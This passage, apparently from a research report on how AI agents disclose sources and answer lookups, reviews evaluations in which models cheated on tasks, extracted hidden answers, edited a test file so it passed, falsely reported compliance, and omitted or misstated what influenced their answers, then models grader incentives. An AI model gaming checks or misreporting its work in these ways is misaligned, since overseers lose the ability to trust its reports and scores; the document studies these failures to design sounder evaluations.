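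The scoring behind these rates was somewhat strict. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and they counted a claim as unsupported if the judging model's verdict was uncertain. An agent may also have used a page that doesn't support its claim. If it copied a figure from the page wrongly, for example, the page is still a used source and belongs in the statement. The agent may also have found a page that fully supports a claim only after writing the claim.

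Some citations go missing because references are lost as agents pass work to one another. Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces where references are lost by comparing sentences with the material each agent received. An agent can rely on material that arrived without a reference, drop the reference it received, or pass on only some of the references. It can also write something that none of its material supports.

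Agents that condensed one document at a time made few mistakes. In AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia, the searcher made mistakes in 3.8% of the excerpts it copied from single pages but in 62.0% of the sentences that summarised several pages. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the errors it introduced were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. These percentages are approximate because the judging model's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

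The researchers then told the orchestrator to avoid unreferenced material and gave it original excerpts instead of rewritten notes. These two changes improved citation recall, as they define it, by about five points. The gain is modest, but it shows that some omissions come from the way a system passes text between agents, since an agent cannot disclose a source if another agent has already dropped its name.

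### AISI's test of self-reports

Lost references cannot explain why an agent would misreport its own actions when asked about them. The most direct evidence comes from *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave five models hacking tasks that required finding a hidden flag inside a simulated computer network. Each task had rules and a defined scope, and AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke a rule or went outside the scope to reach the goal by a shortcut.

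The monitor, a language model, read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning, and labelled both the run and its individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used examples identified by people to estimate how many cases it missed. The resulting rates are lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives them as follows.

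| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, so if the other samples were of similar size, differences of one or two points may be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

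AISI then asked the models whether they had taken any prohibited or suspicious actions. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Even when a model named the action, it often described that action as permitted.

The models' written reasoning was not a dependable substitute. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides how much reasoning, if any, to write for each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI could not do this analysis for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

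Press coverage took these results as evidence of lying. CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* describes models that deceive their own users to finish a task. AISI is more careful. It uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive, and it suggests that some models may have misunderstood the rules. Such a misunderstanding is plausible when the task is to break into computers and only some computers are off limits. CAISI similarly found that its own instructions had not prohibited walkthroughs.

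For a disclosure rule, an agent's failure to report an action is more worrying than its failure to call the action wrong. Readers of a source list need to know that the agent opened a walkthrough, and they can decide for themselves whether that was acceptable.

It is also uncertain how far the results carry over to literature research. One common form of cheating was searching the internet for solutions, which is an answer lookup, but the self-report results combine it with attacks on other systems and attempts to extract answers from the evaluation software. A research agent that opens a paper has usually done nothing forbidden, so it may report the paper more readily than a hacking agent reports an attack on the wrong machine. Research agents could become less likely to report papers if graders deduct points for reading them.

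### Accounts of broken rules in final reports

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examines reports that agents wrote as part of their work, which is closer to how a disclosure statement would be written. The agents did realistic office tasks, and whenever one broke a rule, the researchers sorted its final report into one of five types. The 99 reports from five of the models that often broke rules divide as follows.

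| What the final report did | Reports |
|---|---|
| Falsely reported compliance | 44 |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 35 |
| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 12 |
| Disclosed the violation | 6 |
| Left the violation out | 2 |

Only 18 of these 99 reports admitted a violation, but another 35 contained the relevant fact. All 53 would count as disclosure under a rule that requires agents to report what they did, not whether it was right, but that is still a poor rate.

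Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of 10 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in none of 5. Six of the twelve models disclosed the violation in most of their runs, and these six broke the rules less often than the others. This is a problem for graders because self-reports were least reliable for the agents that most needed checking.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared what coding agents wrote in their reasoning with what they reported. Agents received a specification and a test that contradicted it, so they could pass the test only by departing from the specification. Five models cheated in 467 runs. In 454 of these (97%), the agent recognised the contradiction in its reasoning. In 161 it called the approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 163 it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

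In one run, the test expected "hello world" to contain three words. Qwen3.7-Plus edited the test file, reasoning that a human auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary". It may well have been right, but it submitted no report, so the auditor would have had to find the edit without being told about it.

An auditor who could read the reasoning could have caught nearly all of these cases, but AISI's auditors would have found no reasoning behind most of Claude Opus 4.7's cases. The difference probably comes from how the models produce their reasoning and how long the tasks take. It is therefore worth including reasoning in the log, but if the log doesn't mention a source, a grader cannot treat that as evidence that the agent didn't use it.

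### Experiments with hints

None of these studies establishes that a particular source changed a particular answer. Hint experiments do this in a very simple setting. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model mentions the hint. In effect, they measure recall when one source is known to have been used. They don't measure precision, because they don't include a second hint that had no influence and check whether the model wrongly credits it.

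The recent work builds on *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that paper's results and extends its method. In the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

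Earlier that year, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) had found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The results of three studies of nominally the same model range from 39% to 75%. Young attributes the difference from the Anthropic result to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser criterion for what counts as a mention.

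Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. The rate also varied with the kind of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
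|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The last three hints most closely resemble looking up an answer, and the models acknowledged them most often. Even so, the models failed to acknowledge the hint in a fifth to a third of the answers it influenced.

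The rates depend heavily on how the cases are judged. The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7% with a single model as judge and 82.6% with a combination of keyword rules and three other models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%, which moves it from seventh place to first. Rankings of research agents by the honesty of their disclosures are likely to have the same problem if the disclosures are free text, which is much harder to check than a list of addresses.

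Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers, using a cruder keyword search. The hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but about 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. But the instructions told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask what had influenced them, and people taking a multiple-choice test do not usually note their sources either. The gap is good evidence that models will not volunteer their sources, but weak evidence about what they would do if a rule required a source list.

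Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. This result is more troubling for a disclosure rule because the sources a research agent uses are normally helpful. The comparison covered only one model and a narrow kind of problem, and nobody seems to have repeated it with documents.

### Denials when asked directly

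Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning, so that the model continued as if it had written the sentence itself. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted a reason to leave out Einstein. The insertion reduced the share of lists that included the expected item from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked the models, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?"

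The inserted reasons ranged from mild ones, such as pseudoscientific groups' misuse of Einstein's name, to extreme ones, such as hatred of humans. The table shows how often each model gave the inserted reason when asked.

| Model | Mild reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Otherwise the models usually gave a different explanation, for example that they had wanted a variety of fields. A false explanation is worse than none for anyone trying to trace a result, because it looks complete.

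The true rates may be higher, however, because the paper gives two accounts of which runs received the follow-up question. In one, only runs whose lists omitted the item received it. In the other, all 30,000 runs with an insertion did. With a mild reason, DeepSeek-R1 still included the item in 43.6% of its lists, so it had no omission to explain in those runs. If the total includes them, its rate for real omissions could be as high as about 63% instead of 35.3%.

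In replies to a user, Hao and colleagues found that the models disclosed extreme reasons less often than mild ones, whereas Young found that models acknowledged rule-breaking hints most often in their reasoning. Both findings could hold if models mention an embarrassing influence while reasoning but leave it out of the reply. If research agents behave the same way, they would disclose an ordinary paper more reliably than a leaked answer key.

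The position of the inserted text also changed the model's explanations. The model attributed the omission to the user when the researchers put the instruction in the user's message, but treated the omission as its own decision when they put the instruction in its reasoning. A web page reaches an agent as the result of a tool call, with an address attached, so the agent should find it easier to attribute than a sentence in its own reasoning. An idea that the agent saved to a memory file without the address would be harder to attribute, because it would look like the agent's own when the agent read the file again.

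### Training agents to disclose

If agents don't report honestly by default, developers can train for it. The best-known attempt is OpenAI's work on "confessions", from December 2025. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model gives its main answer and then writes a confession, which is rewarded for honesty separately from the task. If a single score covered both, admitting a shortcut could lower that score, and the model could learn to take shortcuts and hide them.

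The trained models seldom misbehaved without confessing it, so their false-negative rates were low. In source disclosure, a false negative would be a used source that the agent leaves out, so a low rate corresponds to high recall. It does not guarantee precision, because a model that confessed to misbehaving after every answer would have no false negatives, but its confessions would be useless.

*Split Personality Training* raises a different objection, that confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work and could in theory make it worse at that work. Its method puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer switches on only after the model finishes its task. This protects the model's performance, but training the reporter then cannot improve the model's behavior during the task.

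Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a model to disclose influences in its reasoning instead of in a separate report. Their method, verbalization fine-tuning, has two stages. The researchers first train the model on examples in which it explicitly acknowledges the influence of a cue, such as a professor's opinion that points to a wrong answer. They then train it by trial and error on tasks where new cues indicate which wrong answers will earn a high reward, and check whether it still admits to exploiting them.

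*Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel, 2025), a summary from Scale AI, reports that the method increased transparency from 11% to 94%. The method tries only to make the model mention its shortcuts, not to stop it from taking them. That suits a disclosure rule well, since the rule does not prohibit lookups either. But the acknowledgement appears in the reasoning, and Young's results suggest that much of what a model acknowledges there never reaches the final answer. A developer would therefore also need to train the model to include the acknowledgement in its submission.

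Training a model to make one kind of admission may lead it to make others. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that training models on 770 examples of admitting factual mistakes also made them admit to hidden objectives they had been given in their instructions. When questioned over several turns, the trained models revealed these objectives almost every time, even when the instructions told them not to, while untrained models almost never did. If the same held for sources, developers could train on examples that are easy to produce and expect some improvement in how agents report their sources. However, the hidden objectives were still in the models' instructions when the questioning began, whereas a page that an agent read early in a long run may no longer be in its input when it reports its sources.

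No one appears to have tested confessions or verbalization fine-tuning on source disclosure. OpenAI's confessions method targeted misbehaviour, and the cues in the verbalization study were short remarks in the prompt. Reporting which six of 40 pages mattered is a different problem, because the agent must remember more and most of the pages did not affect its answer. No training method can make an agent report reliably on what it drew from model memory unless the trainer knows where the model learned each result.

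A test of source reporting could adapt the alteration method. The trainer would put a distinctive detail into some of the pages, such as an unusual starting point for reducing the step size, and see which details turned up in the agent's work. The agent would earn reward for naming those pages and lose some for naming altered pages that had left no trace. The trainer would have to apply this penalty cautiously, since a page like the one about Linda Lingle can matter without leaving any detail in the result. But without a penalty, the agent could earn the full reward by citing all 40 pages, and checking its list against the log alone would not catch this, because the log would include every page.

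## How graders could score a disclosed lookup

The nonprofit research group METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this measure as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The same evaluation gave an estimate of 11.3 hours when METR counted the runs in which the model cheated as failures, about 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A grader who learns of a lookup, whether from a log or from the agent's own disclosure, has to make a similar choice about how to score the run.

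METR calls it cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, which this report counts as an answer lookup. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, although METR thinks prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat.

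### What METR's three scores measure

A hypothetical example shows how the three conventions work. A model attempts a task ten times, solving it within the rules twice, failing three times, and passing by cheating five times.

| Cheating runs count as | Success rate on the invented task | Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 of 10 (20%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
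| Nothing (discarded) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | 7 of 10 (70%) | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, so the score measures how often the model finishes a task within the rules. This probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if no shortcut had been available. A developer could also raise the score by making the model less likely to cheat, without making it more capable.

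If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model satisfies the grading program by any means. That is useful if the same means would work outside the test. Extracting the answer from hidden code would not work there, because a customer who needs a new program has no finished copy of it on the computer.

Discarding the runs is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it would have solved as on tasks it would have failed. If it mostly cheats when it is stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability. Discarding runs also loses data. If the model had cheated in all ten runs of the invented task, the task would have dropped out of the results. METR was left with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

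METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so 71 hours already extrapolates well beyond the longest task. The lowest figure depends on METR detecting the cheating correctly and on its decision to give cheating no credit. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

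Under all three conventions, Sol would have earned the same score whether it admitted the cheating or hid it.

### Rules that graders already use

CAISI recommends two of the same conventions. If violations are rare, evaluators can find and discard the affected runs. If violations are common, a language model can check every run and mark the violations as failures.

CAISI also advises evaluators to state every rule they intend to enforce and to leave out rules they don't. Its instructions for CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known security flaws, used to prohibit looking up any additional information about the flaw. But CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the attacked program's source code, as human researchers often do. The new instructions allow this but still prohibit looking up other information about the flaw, such as detailed analyses or exploit code. Clearer instructions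 also reduced false alarms when CAISI used models to review transcripts.

*AI models can cheat on evaluations*, from CAISI at NIST, the US standards institute, gives a reason for treating admitted and concealed lookups alike. Whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent matters for a measurement's validity, regardless of what the model intended or understood. An agent that openly reports reading a walkthrough has still not shown that it can solve the puzzle. NIST adds that loopholes disadvantage models that follow the spirit of the instructions. Giving full marks for a disclosed lookup would likewise disadvantage an agent that tried to work out the answer and sometimes failed.

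*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Agents may browse the web, but each paper has a blacklist that covers the original code and any other replications online. A program searches the logs for blacklisted addresses, and people review the matches. The team found violations in 10 of 646 runs and set those scores to 0. The benchmark's instructions call the use of blacklisted material cheating and don't offer a lower penalty to an agent that admits it. Agents can use any other page without naming it or losing points.

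A score of 0 does little to deter an agent that would score close to 0 anyway. Gemini 2.0 Flash accounted for six of the ten disqualified runs, and its other runs on the same papers mostly scored 0.

Contests between people have had similar problems. In a Kaggle contest on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the dataset with summary statistics and a graph, and they used it to their advantage. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) discuss the case in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, which draws on more than a decade of contests at Kaggle, a data science website. They argue that evaluators should consider a test leaked as soon as anyone shares it online, and should keep setting new tasks. New tasks would make answer lookups rarer but wouldn't always prevent them, since the earthquake teams found their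 paper while the contest was still running.

Kaggle contests can allow outside sources under certain conditions. HeroX's *Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction* reproduces the rules of one such contest, which offered $100,000 in prizes for predicting how much share prices fluctuate. Contestants could use external data if it was public, equally accessible to everyone, and free for other contestants. Winners had to hand over their code and documentation. If a submission broke the rules, the sponsor could disqualify it or give the potential winner a week to fix the problem.

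DrivenData, another contest host, required contestants in a beluga whale contest to share on the contest's forum any external data or pre-trained models they used. In *Rules clarifications*, a post on DrivenData's community site, a contestant complained that everyone had announced their models in the final few days, too late for rivals to benefit. The delay would not matter to an auditor, because a late disclosure still shows what the contestant used.

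Capture-the-flag contests, the kind of hacking competition that Cybench's puzzles come from, often let players trade points for hints. *Free or paid hints that users can unlock*, a page in the manual for the contest software CTFd, gives the example of a player with 300 points who unlocks a 50-point hint and has 250 left. Players cannot unlock a hint that requires more points than they have. Cyber Skyline's *Hints* describes a similar system that deducts the points immediately and previews some hints to help players decide whether to unlock them. In both systems, players lose the points even if the hint turns out to be useless. Players cannot conceal that they unlocked a hint, because the platform delivers it and deducts the points, but they would lose no points for reading a walkthrough on the web.

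Tutoring software is more lenient because its purpose is to help students learn. The default homework settings don't penalize students for opening hints, according to Pearson's *Grading settings and how Mastering calculates item scores*. Under other settings, students may lose a little credit for opening a hint or earn a bonus for leaving it closed, according to Pearson's *Wrong answers on hints can affect your score*. ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, reports only whether a student's first attempt at a problem was right. Ostrow, Donnelly and Heffernan (2015) compared 441 alternatives that give partial credit, with different deductions for each hint and each attempt.

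Data on later performance can help graders set such deductions. *Improving Student Modeling Through Partial Credit and Problem Difficulty* describes an earlier "Assistance" model, which groups students by the hints they used and the attempts they made, then estimates how likely students in each group are to get the next problem right. Graders could similarly set the deduction for research agents by checking how agents that looked up one answer perform on related tasks with no answer online.

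Of the rules compared here, DrivenData's is the only one that clearly treats an admitted source more gently than a concealed one:

| Rule | If the agent or contestant admits it | If the grader discovers it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure for a violation (METR, CAISI) | Failure | Failure |
| Blacklist in *PaperBench* | Score of 0 | Score of 0 |
| External data in the Optiver contest | No deduction if public and free | No deduction if public and free |
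| External data in DrivenData's contest | No deduction if public and free | Breach of the rules |
| Paid hints in hacking contests | Price of the hint | Concealment impossible |
| Hints in tutoring software | No deduction or a small one | Concealment impossible |

### A model of the incentive to disclose

The following model is this report's own. An agent has three options: work unaided, look up the answer and disclose it, or look up the answer and conceal it. Full credit is 1. A disclosed lookup earns 1 − d, where d is the discount. The grader catches a concealed lookup with probability p and scores it −F, so F = 0 means a score of zero and a larger F means a penalty below zero. If the grader misses the lookup, the agent gets full credit. On average, a concealed lookup earns

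(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−F) = 1 − p(1 + F).

Disclosure earns at least as much if 1 − d ≥ 1 − p(1 + F), which simplifies to

d ≤ p(1 + F).

Working unaided succeeds with probability q and has a cost c, which covers time and computing power in the same units as the score. It earns q − c on average. The agent does at least as well this way as with a disclosed lookup if q − c ≥ 1 − d, or

d ≥ 1 − q + c.

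A grader who wants the agent to attempt the task unaided, and to disclose any lookup it does make, needs a discount d that meets both conditions. If q = 0.7, c = 0.1 and F = 0, d must lie between 0.4 and p, the share of concealed lookups the grader catches. If the grader catches half, the range is only 0.4 to 0.5. With d = 0.45, the agent earns 0.60 by working unaided, 0.55 from a disclosed lookup and 0.50 from a concealed one.

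If the grader catches only 30% of concealed lookups, a concealed lookup earns 0.70 on average, which is more than working unaided does. Changing the discount d can't fix this, because neither score depends on it. The grader has to improve detection or add a penalty for concealment.

Automatic failure, as in *PaperBench*, corresponds to d = 1 and F = 0. Disclosing a lookup then scores as well as concealing it only if the grader catches every concealed lookup, so an agent trained on these scores would have no incentive to disclose.

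Harder tasks need larger discounts. The table keeps c at 0.1 and varies the chance of unaided success.

| Chance of unaided success (q) | Smallest discount | Detection rate needed with no penalty | Penalty needed if the grader catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 70% | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |

In the last row, working unaided earns nothing on average, so a disclosed lookup must also earn nothing. This is awkward because evaluators often care most about hard tasks. The grader also doesn't know q in advance, since the test is usually meant to estimate it.

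Penalties discourage concealment, but they also hurt honest agents who are wrongly flagged. Suppose the grader treats a share r of correct unaided solutions as concealed lookups. Working unaided then earns q(1 − r(1 + F)) − c. With q = 0.7, c = 0.1, F = 1 and r = 10%, this is 0.46, and the smallest workable discount rises to 0.54. A grader who catches 30% of concealed lookups could still use a discount between 0.54 and 0.6. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, which is how often a reviewing model flagged sound projects in the earlier test of AI-written papers, the smallest discount would be 0.82. That is above the 0.6 limit, so no discount would work. If graders use penalties, a human therefore needs to check each flagged run.

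### Assumptions behind the model

The model assumes that an agent behaves as if it were maximising its average score. This can be roughly true even if agents calculate nothing, because training on scores favours behaviour that scores higher. The model also assumes that a lookup takes no effort and always gives the right answer. An open research problem may have no answer to look up, in which case an agent has an incentive to conceal a lookup only if it provides partial help.

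It treats p as known, although CAISI does not estimate how many cases its reviews miss. Tasks with no honest solution could help. NIST mentions that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. Every pass on such a task is a cheat, so a grader could count how many passes a monitor flags. The result might not carry over to lookups, which can leave different traces from other forms of cheating.

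p is also unlikely to stay constant. METR warns that if future models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. A penalty that lowers p by teaching models to evade detection could make concealment more attractive than before. Asking the agent will not make up for weak monitoring, since AISI found that models did not reliably report cheating when asked.

The probability p of detecting undisclosed recall from model memory is close to zero, so almost any score discount for disclosing it gives the agent a reason not to disclose it.

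The model also gives the agent only one way to conceal a lookup. A real agent can disclose a harmless overview and omit the page with the answer. If the grader applies the discount for the overview without checking further, the agent may lose less credit than it would for full disclosure. The grader therefore has to compare the agent's statement with the log even when the agent has disclosed a lookup.

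### When the goal is a useful result

The lower limit on the discount exists only because the evaluator wants the agent to try the task without help. The company in the invented run only wanted a model with a lower error and was happy for the agent to look things up. For such a company, the condition d ≥ 1 − q + c disappears and only d ≤ p(1 + F) remains.

A discount of zero always meets that condition. Disclosed and concealed lookups earn the same if concealment is never detected, and disclosure earns more if there is any chance of detection. A company in this position should give full marks for disclosed lookups and penalize only concealed ones. The agent would then acknowledge Okafor and Lindqvist without losing marks.

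This applies only to lookups that improve the result outside the test. Sol extracted an expected answer, which gave METR a passing score but no evidence that Sol could write the program. Disclosing the extraction would not have made it more useful.

### Separate scores for aided and unaided work

Evaluators often want to know both what an agent can deliver and what it can do alone, but a single discounted score combines the two. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks with a discount of 0.45.

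| | Solved unaided | Disclosed lookups | Failed | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 50 | 30 | 20 | 66.5 |
| Second agent | 66 | 1 | 33 | 66.6 |

The discounted scores are almost equal. A company that needs finished work should choose the first agent, which delivered 80 correct results, while the second agent delivered 67. An evaluator who wants to predict performance on unsolved problems has some reason to prefer the second. Reporting the unaided successes and the total separately would give each the number they need.

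The first agent's unaided score of 50 is a minimum, because it might have solved some of the other 30 tasks without a lookup. METR's lowest figure for Sol has the same weakness. An evaluator can repeat those tasks in new sessions with the helpful sources blocked, as Anthropic did with the 11 BrowseComp problems. If the first agent then solved 18 of the 30, its unaided score would be 68 and it would probably be the better choice for both purposes. The sessions must be new because an agent that still has the answer in its input or memory file is working with help.

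Without such reruns, separate scores bring back the incentive to conceal lookups. A disclosed lookup adds nothing to the unaided score (a discount of 1), and a developer who advertises that score gains from every lookup the grader misses. A rerun gives the honest agent another chance, worth q − c, or 0.6 in the running example. If the grader catches half of all concealed lookups, concealing one is worth 0.5, so disclosure is better. The sponsor of the Optiver contest could offer a similar second chance by allowing a week for corrections.

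Reruns cost money, especially when each run takes days, but the evaluator needs them only for tasks with lookups. They are worth the money when the unaided score will influence an important decision, such as whether an agent could automate research. Developers who train agents usually need one number for each run, so a discounted score may be more practical for them.

### When a discount becomes a licence

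Players in a hacking contest can buy hints without doing anything wrong, because the organisers sell them. Giving reduced credit for disclosed lookups can likewise turn an act that the evaluator wanted to discourage into one that an agent may choose in exchange for a lower score. In the model, this happens whenever d is below 1 − q + c. The agent then looks up every answer it can find, discloses each lookup, and never shows whether it could have solved the task on its own.

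If only lookups can earn a reward for disclosure, the reward gives agents more reason to look answers up instead of working them out. Suppose the grader deducts 0.45 from a full score of 1 for a lookup and adds 0.1 for disclosing it. The bonus raises the lookup's score from 0.55 to 0.65, above the 0.60 for working unaided, so the agent stops trying to work unaided.

It is safer to give the bonus for any accurate statement, including a true statement that the agent looked nothing up. Honest unaided work and disclosed lookups then gain the same amount, so the bonus doesn't affect the choice between them. A concealed lookup keeps the bonus only if the grader misses the lookup. With a bonus b, the upper limit on the discount rises from p(1 + F) to p(1 + F + b), or from 0.5 to 0.55 in the example. OpenAI's confession training also rewards honesty separately from the task, but this calculation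 holds only if the grader checks the statements against the log.

Some lookups should earn no credit even when the agent discloses them. If an agent could break into the grading system, disclose it and still earn 0.55, the discount would reward the attack. The grader can list prohibited actions and sources in the instructions, as CAISI and *PaperBench* do, and fail any run that uses them. The discount would then apply only to pages the agent was allowed to open. Under the same model, the agent gains nothing by admitting a prohibited lookup, so enforcing the list depends entirely on monitoring.

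A flat discount also lowers the score by the same amount whether a page supplied the whole answer or one setting. *PaperBench* divides its 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded requirements. A grader with a breakdown like that could discount only the requirements that a source helped the agent meet, if someone can measure what the source contributed.

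## Testing what the sources contributed

One way to measure what a source contributed is to give it to fresh agents and see how close they get to the same result. Ning, Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University turn this idea into a procedure called the Discovery Certification Protocol in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026). A grader could use such measurements instead of guessing how much of a score to withhold for a lookup.

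Suppose an agent reads some web pages, runs experiments and submits a program. The testers then start new agents, called challengers, with the same model, tools and budget. They give the challengers every page the first agent saw but nothing it learned from its experiments. If a challenger matches the program's score by any valid method, the pages and the model's existing knowledge were enough to reach that score without the first agent's experiments.

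### Recording and replaying the web

The challengers must receive exactly what the first agent received, so the protocol routes all web requests from the first run through a gateway, a program that logs each query, the time of the response and the exact text returned to the model.

The team's software, *DCP Harness*, disables the model's own web tools. The agent requests a page by writing to a file, and the software fetches the page if its address is on an approved list. Challengers have no live access and get an exact replay of the pages from the first run. *PACE* (2026), which tests agents on mathematical proofs, uses a similar gateway that saves search results and returns the saved copy when an agent repeats a query. Each entry in its log is cryptographically linked to the one before, which makes later changes easy to detect.

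Because the replay comes from the log, an agent cannot weaken the test by leaving a page out of its source list. A tester could also use the replay to check the list, by giving one group of challengers all 40 pages and another only the pages the agent disclosed. If the second group did clearly worse, the agent probably omitted something that mattered.

### The three gates

One of the team's audits involved a task in SQLite, a widely used database program. The agent could choose four of 16 query types to speed up by building indexes. Four types made up most of the traffic, but the agent did not know which. Its score was the share of the database's work that its choice saved.

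Gate 1 checks that the result is useful. Testers compare it with a baseline on data no agent has seen, and the gain must reach a minimum set before the run. The agent read two pages of SQLite documentation and made a first choice that saved less than 4% of the work. After the software reported the work for each type of query, the agent chose the four busy types and saved 88.55%.

Gate 2 is the test with challengers. They received the task and both documentation pages, but no traffic figures. If x is the original score and ε a small tolerance, a valid solution counts as a recovery when

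score ≥ x − ε.

The result fails at this gate if any challenger recovers it, which here meant reaching a threshold of 0.8805. None of the 96 challengers did, and the best scored 0.6734.

Gate 3 measures whether the agent's own experiments helped. The testers start pairs of fresh agents from a point saved before the first experiment. One agent in each pair gets real traffic figures for its choices, and the other gets messages in the same format that show equal figures for every type of query. All 30 agents with real figures reached the threshold, and none of the other 30 did. Uninformative messages might confuse an agent, so the testers also compared two kinds of them on tasks that agents could solve from the starting information, and found no difference in 60 pairs.

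The SQLite result was very likely to pass Gate 2, because no public documentation describes which queries a private database receives. Someone picking four of the 16 types at random would find all four busy ones once in 1,820 tries. In a second audit, of a simulated chemical catalyst, the testers hid the best of 32,768 recipes and got the same counts at Gates 2 and 3. Both audits are useful checks that the procedure works when the testers know the answer, but they are weak evidence about how it would handle a real discovery.

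### What 96 failures show

Let p be the chance that one challenger recovers the result. The chance that n independent challengers all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p, the testers choose a small error rate α and find the value of p at which that many failures would have probability α:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

With α = 0.01 and n = 96, the bound is 0.0468. If the true chance were higher than 4.68%, 96 failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. Ning and colleagues require a bound of at most 0.05, which takes at least 90 attempts (log(0.01)/log(0.95) = 89.8).

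The bound still leaves room for a method that works only occasionally, as the next table shows.

| Chance of recovery per attempt | Chance that 96 attempts include a recovery |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 1% | 61.9% |
| 3% | 94.6% |
| 5% | 99.3% |

If a method works 1% of the time, only 61.9% of such audits will find it, and the rest will wrongly suggest that challengers can't reach the result. Testers would need 459 attempts per audit to find it 99% of the time.

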